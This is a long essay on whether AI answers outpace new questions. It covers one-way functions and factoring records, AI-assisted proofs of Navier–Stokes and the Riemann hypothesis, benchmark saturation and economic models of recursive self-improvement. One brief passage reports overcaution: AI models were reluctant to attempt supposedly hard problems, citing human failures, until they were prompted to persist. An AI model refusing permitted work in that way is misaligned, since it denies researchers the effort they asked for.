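An examiner usually needs to know the answers as well as the questions. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo explored this in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. In a well-known anecdote, Gauss's teacher told the class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, expecting it to keep them busy, and the boy answered almost at once. In Impagliazzo's version, the humiliated teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge, so he looks for problems that Gauss cannot solve but whose answers Grouse can present to the class.

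Whether Grouse can succeed depends on unproven facts about computation. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds.

| World | What is true there | What happens in class |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Gauss finds any answer that Grouse could check |
| Heuristica | NP has hard cases, but they are hard to find | Grouse takes about as long to find a hard problem as Gauss takes to solve it |
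| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but one-way functions do not exist | Gauss fails, but Grouse does not know the answer either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Grouse wins |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Grouse and another pupil can even agree on a problem and its answer aloud, in front of Gauss |

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A program can compute f(x) from x in polynomial time, but if x is a random input of length n, any polynomial-time program given only f(x) has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the chance eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

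Grouse needs a one-way function because he has to produce the problem and its answer together. Suppose he uses a quick procedure that turns a string of random digits into a problem with its answer. If Gauss could work back from the problem to any string that produces it, he could run the procedure himself and read off the answer. So Grouse can win only if the step from the digits to the problem is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Conversely, anyone with a one-way function f can pick x at random, compute f(x) and ask for an input that produces it. Some of Absolute Zero's Python problems had this form.

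If one-way functions exist, P and NP must differ, because a program that could solve every NP problem quickly could also reverse any such function. But P and NP could differ even if one-way functions don't exist, because hard cases could be too rare for Grouse to find, as in Heuristica. An endless supply of hard questions is certain, but nobody has proved that a setter can quickly produce hard questions together with their answers.

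### Multiplying primes

Multiplication is the best-known candidate for a one-way function. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method for ordinary computers can recover primes of that size from their product in a realistic time. The encryption system RSA relies on this difference, often with products 2,048 bits (about 617 digits) long.

The factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using about 4,900 days of graphics processor (GPU) time, at an estimated cost of $414,000. AI agents helped write and tune the software. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number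 in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years and software that Claude had helped adapt.

Both records used an existing factoring algorithm, the general number field sieve. The usual formula for its running time, which leaves out some smaller terms, suggests that a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one, or about a trillion GPU-years. If compute grew fourfold a year, that much work would be feasible after about 17 years, but by then a setter could have moved on to longer primes with almost no extra effort.

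This comparison assumes that nobody finds a much better method. A large quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time, and nobody has ruled out a fast method for ordinary computers. Rzeczpospolita describes rumours in November 2026 that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, but no company had publicly shown that it could do so.

The same uncertainty applies to other candidates for one-way functions. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems underlie new encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, concluded that the difficulty of breaking such systems grows much more slowly with their size than experts had believed. At the sizes in use, however, the new attack needs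 far more computation than older ones, so it doesn't make these systems easier to break in practice.

### Hard questions and worthwhile ones

The main objection to using these theorems in an argument about AI is that a hard question need not be worth asking. The time hierarchy proof constructs a problem purely so that faster programs cannot solve it, and the answer has no other use. A machine could generate any number of questions about whether random programs stop within 2^1000 steps, and leaving them unanswered would not hold science back.

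Some questions that people care about belong to these hard families. Goldbach's conjecture and Fermat's last theorem are both halting questions, since a program could search for a counterexample and stop if it found one. Wiles could still prove Fermat's last theorem because Turing showed only that no single method works for every program, and Wiles needed a method for just one program.

Even when a natural problem is provably hard in general, the cases people meet may be manageable. Complexity theorists have proved that deciding who can force a win in chess takes exponential time as the board grows. But people play on a board with 64 squares, and a program can beat every human player without playing perfectly. Similarly, the Swedish route problem belongs to an NP-complete family, yet researchers solved that case completely. Fourteen months earlier, they already had a route that was within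 0.01 percent of the best possible length, though this was not yet proven, and a driver would have lost almost nothing by using it.

An open problem's reputation is not a reliable guide to its difficulty either. Mathematicians had failed for about 50 years to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and lines. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had produced a proof in under an hour with 64 agents working in parallel. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who called the proof "short, elementary" and thought that people could have found it in the 1980s. In his view, the key step was a small, counterintuitive variation on an approach that a person would probably have tried once and abandoned. Bloom expects AI to settle more problems that need only existing theory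 and a lot of patience, but he thinks these are probably a small proportion of open problems and that nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

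## Counting answers against questions in mathematics and benchmarks

Nobody knows in advance which open problems are easy, but one way to find out is to look at which ones AI systems have solved. Mathematics suits a count of solved problems because mathematicians publish lists of open problems and usually agree on whether one is solved. Benchmarks, the fixed tests that developers use to compare models, allow a second count. People have to write the benchmark questions, so this count shows whether question writers can keep up with the models.

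### From old papers to new proofs

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems listed as open. Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in published papers he did not know about. The list of open problems got shorter, but mathematicians had already solved the ones that were removed.

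First Proof, in February 2026, was a better test. Eleven mathematicians set ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) and gave anyone with an AI system about a week to prove them. When the organisers tested AI models on the problems, the models wrote a confident proof of every lemma, but only two were correct, as Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and at first thought that six of its proofs were probably right. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company counted at least five and conceded that another it had believed correct was wrong. For some problems, people had picked the best of several attempts.

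Outsiders set the list of questions for First Proof in advance, so the failures are as visible as the successes. That is not true of most of the later results.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about n points in a plane. He thought the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. According to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from an institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, nine mathematicians verified the proof in a companion paper. One wrote that they would have recommended the proof without hesitation if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

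*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenAI's next and larger batch, which covered ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI published the proofs in Lean and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that none of the ten main files contains a "sorry", the placeholder that makes Lean accept a step without a proof. However, Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of a file matches the conjecture in the title, so a person has to compare the two.

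### A Millennium problem for a few million dollars

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. This question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that such a flow can break down. In its example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex then spirals inwards, becoming thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

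OpenAI had set groups of agents to work on different versions of the problem, some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It also gave them easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), and found a breakdown there. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution, which made Navier–Stokes easier to solve. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and produced its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours.

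The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the agents ran on a different model whose costs are unknown. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, over 3,000 times the cost of each of the ten earlier results. This fits the estimate of "several million dollars" by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

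Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms alone to cut costs fourfold each year. At that rate, repeating a $6.5 million run would cost about $1,600 after six years.

These figures leave out the human work that the agents built on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow, into a flow that breaks down. But the force driving that flow was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The missing step was a similar construction with a smooth force.

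Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also spent almost a year on closely related problems, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their progress. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's proof for the full Navier–Stokes problem followed a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler solution used totally different means, and denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes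 its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the Lean check, which anyone can run, cannot settle where the ideas came from.

A rumour that a problem has been solved can also save a great deal of search, because people who hear it learn that the problem is solvable with current methods. That is often the main uncertainty when deciding how much to spend on it.

### The October manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

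On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, then withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

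Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Lean proofs accompanied about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which takes in and returns complex numbers. It states that, apart from a known series of exceptions, every input for which the function equals zero has a real part of one half. Those inputs determine how far the number of primes below a given limit can differ from its estimate.

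The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The day after its release, volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, so a bug in just one of them would not let a mistake through.

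| Result | Reported computation or effort | Checking by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results (summer) | Under $2,000 each | Lean proofs of all ten |
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (September) | 130 billion output tokens, several million dollars | Lean proof |
| 372 problems (October) | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result | Lean proofs of about 42% of main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |
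| Riemann hypothesis (November) | About six weeks of work by Alpöge with Claude | Lean proof that outside experts certified |

On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge also published a paper with Buckmaster claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

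The Clay Institute takes longer to accept a proof than the proof checkers do. On 22 November it still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Failures and the true cost of an answer

A developer that reports only its successes makes each answer look cheaper than it was. If every attempt costs about the same,

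cost per answer = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Willison noticed that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had failed to solve after spending $2,000 on each. If it tried 20 problems to get its ten results, each result cost $4,000 on average. If it tried 1,000, each cost $200,000.

The October release is more informative because OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, nearly 11 for each of the 372 in the release. If the unsuccessful attempts took as long as the successful ones, each published answer needed about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro instead of three. The true figure could be higher, since a model can stop as soon as it finds a proof but has no signal to stop when it fails. It could also be lower, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant and may have left out minor solutions to some of the 4,000.

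Sutherland argued that OpenAI should publish the failures too. Besides showing the cost, they would help researchers estimate how many problems have a success rate close to zero, and so how much further attempts would help. Nobody can estimate this from the successes alone. Other researchers could also try the failed problems with the next model and see whether the remaining ones had become much more expensive.

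The denominator is also uncertain because the model may have set some of the October questions itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected this because some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. It also reports that OpenAI did not respond to a question about it. If the mathematicians are right, part of the count does not measure success on questions set in advance, since anyone who starts from what can be proved and then writes the matching question will never record a failure. The model would also have been producing new questions for research mathematics, which the small setters trained on programs and school problems did not do.

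### Which problems fell first

Most of the early successes came from problems that may have been easier than they looked. After the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, Sutherland suggested in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students then spend less time on it. He expected language models to find more cases of "supposedly 'hard' problems having 'easy' solutions." AI models have also been reluctant to attempt such problems, often citing people's failed attempts as a reason not to try. OpenAI prompted its model to spend at least eight hours on the conjecture before thinking of giving up.

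This would make early results a poor guide to later ones. Once AI systems have solved the neglected problems, their success rate may fall because only the deeper ones are left.

But neglect cannot explain the results since September. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century and on Navier–Stokes for about 90 years. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Professional-level forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of 2026.

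People helped choose the direction for both results. The agents working on Navier–Stokes could build on the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, before Claude supplied key steps. So no AI system is yet known to have solved a famous problem with neither recent human progress to build on nor a person to guide it. But a mathematician who solved either problem would also have used other people's methods, and few would think less of the proof for that reason.

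### No count of new questions

To test the claim that answers lead to new questions, somebody would also have to count the questions that these results raised. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Additions to Bloom's website can't provide one, because the site collects problems that Erdős posed. New entries are usually problems that somebody found in an old paper, rather than questions prompted by a recent answer.

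Only some answers create new questions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof drew attention to whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, which it left open. That question was not new, since the Clay Institute had included it in its description of the problem in 2000.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably answered more questions than it raised, at least at first. Mathematicians have published many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and the proof turns all of them into unconditional theorems. It also superseded one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, which claimed that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. A tally of answers would count the October result and the November proof separately, even though the proof immediately implies the October result.

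The proof has not explained why the hypothesis is true. Hardly anyone had doubted it, and mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it might contain. Tao said in March that they prized such problems because solving one would probably require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two existing types. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the announcement: "Now the work on RH can begin". If that work produces new concepts, they will raise new questions, as Rescher's account of presuppositions predicts. That may take years, so a count of new questions made now would be too low.

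### A queue for human readers

Checking the Riemann proof took very little computing. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival proof of about 900 pages without AI. Other mathematicians were still working through it in late November, months after he shared a draft with them.

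Reading the machine's proof will take far longer. Alpöge said that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and he admits that he does not yet understand all of the argument. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Calegari defended Alpöge but wrote that a proof and the understanding of it are now quite different things.

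The October manuscripts left more for experts to check because more than half of the main results had no Lean proof. If the same proportion applies to the manuscripts, about 420 of the 722 need an expert to check the argument line by line. If each check took two weeks, checking them all would take one person 16 years, or 100 people two months. A machine produced the average result with the equivalent of three hours' thinking. The writing makes checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him.

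Expert review may therefore limit how quickly answers become usable knowledge. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean removes much of that burden, and AI systems can now write the Lean versions of proofs themselves. Medicine and materials science have no comparable tool, so an unexplained answer in those fields would still have to be tested by experiment.

### Benchmarks with a short life

In benchmarks, questions are scarcer than answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces how tests of mathematical reasoning moved from school arithmetic to research problems in about five years. Each new test took more expertise to write and more effort to check than the last, and models mastered it sooner.

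| Benchmark | Released | When a model passed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 2021 | After about three years |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2021 | By December 2024 |
| AIME 2025 (a competition for strong school students) | 2025 | On release |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level problems) | July 2025 | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive tasks) | March 2026 | Not yet with standard software |

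FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's collection. The best score was about 5% at its launch and 31% in December 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. Fourteen months after the tier's launch, Epoch AI declared it saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

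The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 around tasks that people can all solve but models could not. The best score rose from 0.5% in the release month to 62.7% by early September, when Astra took the test with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Whether the test is saturated depends on how much help from software a model may have.

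### Why useful test questions run short

A test question is useful for comparing two models only if one of them is noticeably more likely to get it right. Marro and colleagues describe this with a standard formula from the statistics of games,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − θ)))

where β is the model's ability and θ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

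If two models' abilities differ by 1, their chances of correctly answering a question midway between them are 62% and 38%. On a question that is easier by 5, their chances are 99.6% and 98.9%. Telling the models apart by the usual statistical rule of thumb, a gap of two standard errors, would take about 31 questions of the first kind or about 1,250 of the second. Questions that are far too hard are just as uninformative. A benchmark becomes less able to distinguish between models as they improve because the difficulty of its questions is fixed.

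Replacing the questions gets harder as the models improve. Marro and colleagues call the end of this process the post-comprehension regime, in which people can't do at least one of four things: reliably write questions that challenge the best models, verify the reference answers, judge a whole solution, or distinguish a hard question from a badly stated one. FrontierMath already showed some of these difficulties. Its problems can take experts hours or days to solve, and Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them.

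This is the reverse of the claim that questions outpace answers, but it applies only to the narrow set of questions suitable for a test, which must have a trustworthy answer and measure an ability people care about. Questions outside that set, such as whether a program halts or what the factors of a huge number are, can still be too hard for every model.

The shortage also makes progress harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that models have recently improved and saturated benchmarks faster, which they take as a sign that the models' abilities have grown faster than linearly. But once a model scores close to 100%, the test shows only that its ability is somewhere above the top of the scale, so scores would look the same whether ability then levelled off or rose sharply.

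### Letting models examine each other

Marro and colleagues propose that models write the questions and look for mistakes in each other's answers. Their method relies on an alleged mistake being easier to check than a whole answer. A reader who can't confirm that a 50-page proof is valid can often still check a single alleged error, such as a counterexample to one of its lemmas.

One model writes a question and its answer. The other models attack both, and the question stays in the test only if none of them can show that it is badly stated or that the answer is wrong. A second model then answers the question, and the first model either accepts that answer or points out a specific error. Other models judge the dispute, and people decide only when those judges disagree. An answer counts as correct if no critic refutes it.

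In a mathematics trial with eight models, the rankings were stable and agreed well with scores on human-written tests. They also changed little when weaker models replaced the human judges, which is encouraging if people are to keep judging systems better at mathematics than they are.

The method has the same weakness as a loop in which a solver grades itself by agreement, though to a lesser degree. If all the models make the same mistake, none of them will refute it. And because each author must answer its own question, no question can be harder than the best author can solve. The method can therefore rank models without showing how much remains beyond all of them.

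Open problems avoid that ceiling. They need no answer key if a proof checker can judge the result, which is partly why AI companies have turned to them. But each problem can be used only once, because its solution becomes public. The October release also showed that the test is fair only if somebody fixes the list of problems beforehand and reports the failures.

### Research without an answer key

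Much research has neither a proof checker nor an answer key, and here the evidence is less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way.

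Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been strict because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The models are also older than the ones that solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, but a newer model would face the same difference between the tasks. A Lean proof is finished when the checker accepts it, while in an open-ended project somebody has to decide which experiment is worth running, whether its result means what it seems to, and when the evidence is strong enough to stop.

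## Whether research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

If each answer takes more compute than the last, the long-run pace of research depends on how steeply that amount rises. Two simple cases show how much this matters. In both, the total compute that AI systems have used for research grows fourfold a year.

In the first case, the compute needed for an answer is proportional to its place in the sequence, so the hundredth answer takes 100 units and the thousandth takes 1,000. The first N answers together take about N²/2 units, so four times the compute produces twice as many answers. In the second case, each answer takes twice as much compute as the one before, so four times the compute produces only two more answers. The table starts from 100 answers.

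| Years later | Compute spent so far (relative) | Total answers if the nth costs n units | Total answers if each costs double the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | about 200 | 102 |
| 5 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 | 110 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 100,000 | 120 |

Answers get harder without limit in both cases, but in the first, the total number of answers still doubles every year. Even if the nth answer needed n³ units of compute, the total would grow by about 41% a year. Progress slows to a fixed number of answers a year only if the compute needed multiplies by a constant factor from one answer to the next.

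Even the first case depends on compute continuing to grow. If AI systems used the same amount of compute every year from now on, the number of answers would take four years to double and another 16 to double again.

### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Rescher believed that science resembles the second case. As Owen Cotton-Barratt explains in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a roughly steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. He inferred that the number of discoveries grows with the logarithm of the resources. In *Epistemetrics*, he named this law after the historian Edward Gibbon and discussed it in the same chapter as Kant's principle that answers raise new questions.

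Rescher explained the law by the limits of scientific instruments, which Cotton-Barratt considers too narrow. His own explanation is that a field contains many unrelated problems that require vastly different amounts of resources, and people first solve the ones that need the fewest. If these requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in resources solves about the same number of additional problems, as with repeated attempts on a benchmark. Cotton-Barratt's examples include new drugs, which US regulators have approved at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing research budgets. He expects returns to be better than logarithmic when a field is new and worse when it is nearly exhausted.

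*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people in each field. The logarithmic law fitted except in the early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. Under a square-root law, four times the effort produces twice the result, as in the first case above. Both cases therefore seem to occur in the history of science, and research on large AI models may be young enough to be in the more favourable one.

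Wagner-Döbler also found that returns grew more slowly when the standard of quality was higher. The number of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics grew at least as fast as effort. Rescher's law concerns the few results that matter most, so a large batch of machine-written proofs is compatible with it.

More recent data covers all of science but relies on a rougher measure of knowledge. Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024) reports that physicists analyzed 213 million papers published from 1800 to 2020, along with 7.6 million patents. They concluded that knowledge had grown linearly while publications grew exponentially.

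### More researchers for the same progress

Economists have looked for the same pattern in technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth of research effort with the progress it produced. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a given area of chip about every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

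Farming shows a similar decline in research productivity. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) summarises the crop data from the same project, in which research effort rose by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the measure. Soybean yields kept growing by about 1% a year, while growth in corn yields seemed to slow. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study in 2020 found that the decline also occurred outside the United States.

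One explanation for research getting harder is the "burden of knowledge", a term used by the economist Benjamin Jones (not Bloom's co-author Charles Jones). As knowledge accumulates, young researchers need longer to reach the frontier, so they start later, specialise more narrowly and depend more on teams. The burden should be smaller for AI, because a developer can train a model once and then run thousands of copies that all know the same things, whereas every new human researcher has to learn the field from scratch.

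The economist Brad DeLong objected to the word "harder". In *Must-Read* (2017), he counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which makes modern chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did. Each researcher achieves an eighteenth of what a researcher achieved then if progress is measured in doublings, but nearly two million times as much if it is measured in transistors.

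Cotton-Barratt's essay helps reconcile the two measures. If two breakthroughs each halve the cost of a product, together they cut it to a quarter. Breakthroughs arriving at a slow, steady rate can therefore produce exponential improvement in the technology, even if each takes more work than the last. For chips, that work also rose fairly gradually. An 18-fold increase over 25 doublings means that each doubling took about 12% more research than the one before, compared with 100% more in the second case above.

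### Chollet and Naam on self-improving AI

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, applied the argument to AI that improves itself. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that science makes only linear progress, even though past results speed up current research and the number of scientists grows exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI to stagnate unless people gave it exponentially more computing power. With that increase, it might make linear progress, or somewhat faster progress if the computing power grew fast enough.

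In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that civilisation is already a self-improving system and advances at a roughly linear pace. Crivello replied in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that civilisation has already gone exponential. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) recasts the question as how the power of a thinking system grows with more resources and further optimisation, which is close to asking how many resources the next answer will require.

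A weakness of Chollet's comparison is that scientific discoveries did not turn directly into more scientists, because each new scientist still had to grow up and train for years. An AI company that makes its models twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same hardware the next day. Science has never been able to turn results into researchers that quickly, so its record can't show what effect this would have.

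The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that such a loop may exist but argues that designing a mind could get harder faster than the designer gets smarter. If the work of designing a system grows with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as the last faces a design job four times as large and does it at twice the speed. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence grows only linearly.

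A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) works out another version, in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T it reaches about T log T, barely faster than linear growth. The post compares this with chess, where exponentially better machines may make only linear gains in play. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* also cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware produce linear gains. DeLong's objection about units applies here too. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the stronger player's odds by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds.

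### The growth model behind AI forecasts

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. One common form is

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

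To keep A doubling at a steady rate, research effort R has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) with each doubling. If AI systems do all the research and their number grows in proportion to A, each doubling of A also doubles R. That is more than enough when λ/β is above 1, so progress accelerates, but too little when λ/β is below 1, so progress slows down. Replacing R with A in the equation gives the same result, since dA/dt becomes A^(1+λ−β) and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β.

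The table shows what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | 4 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 0.7 times as long | 3 months |

In the last row, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years. That is impossible, so some limit the formula leaves out must take effect before then.

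Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This rule gives very different results for chips and soybeans. For soybeans, the table assumes 40 years of 1% growth. For AI, it uses the paper's estimates, in which both efficiency and effort have tripled each year.

| Field | Doublings of output | Doublings of research effort | λ/β |
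|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 25 | 4.2 | about 6 |
| Soybean yield | 0.6 | 2.6–4.6 | 0.1–0.2 |
| AI algorithms (per year) | 1.6 | 1.6 | about 1 |

Ideas became harder to find in the chip industry, but the industry's ratio is still far above 1. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, Moore's law would have accelerated. So falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an AI takeoff. Whether one happens depends on how quickly productivity falls compared with how quickly progress adds researchers.

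Estimates of λ/β for AI are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. Studies that Cunningham and colleagues review estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows between 1.5-fold a year, in small training runs, and tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If research effort tripled each year, λ/β would be between 0.4 and 2.1. The growth of research effort is also uncertain and may have jumped recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

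### An estimate from September 2026

In practice, AI systems do only part of the research, so λ/β alone does not show whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: λ/β, the degree to which better models increase research effort, and the degree to which more efficient algorithms improve the models.

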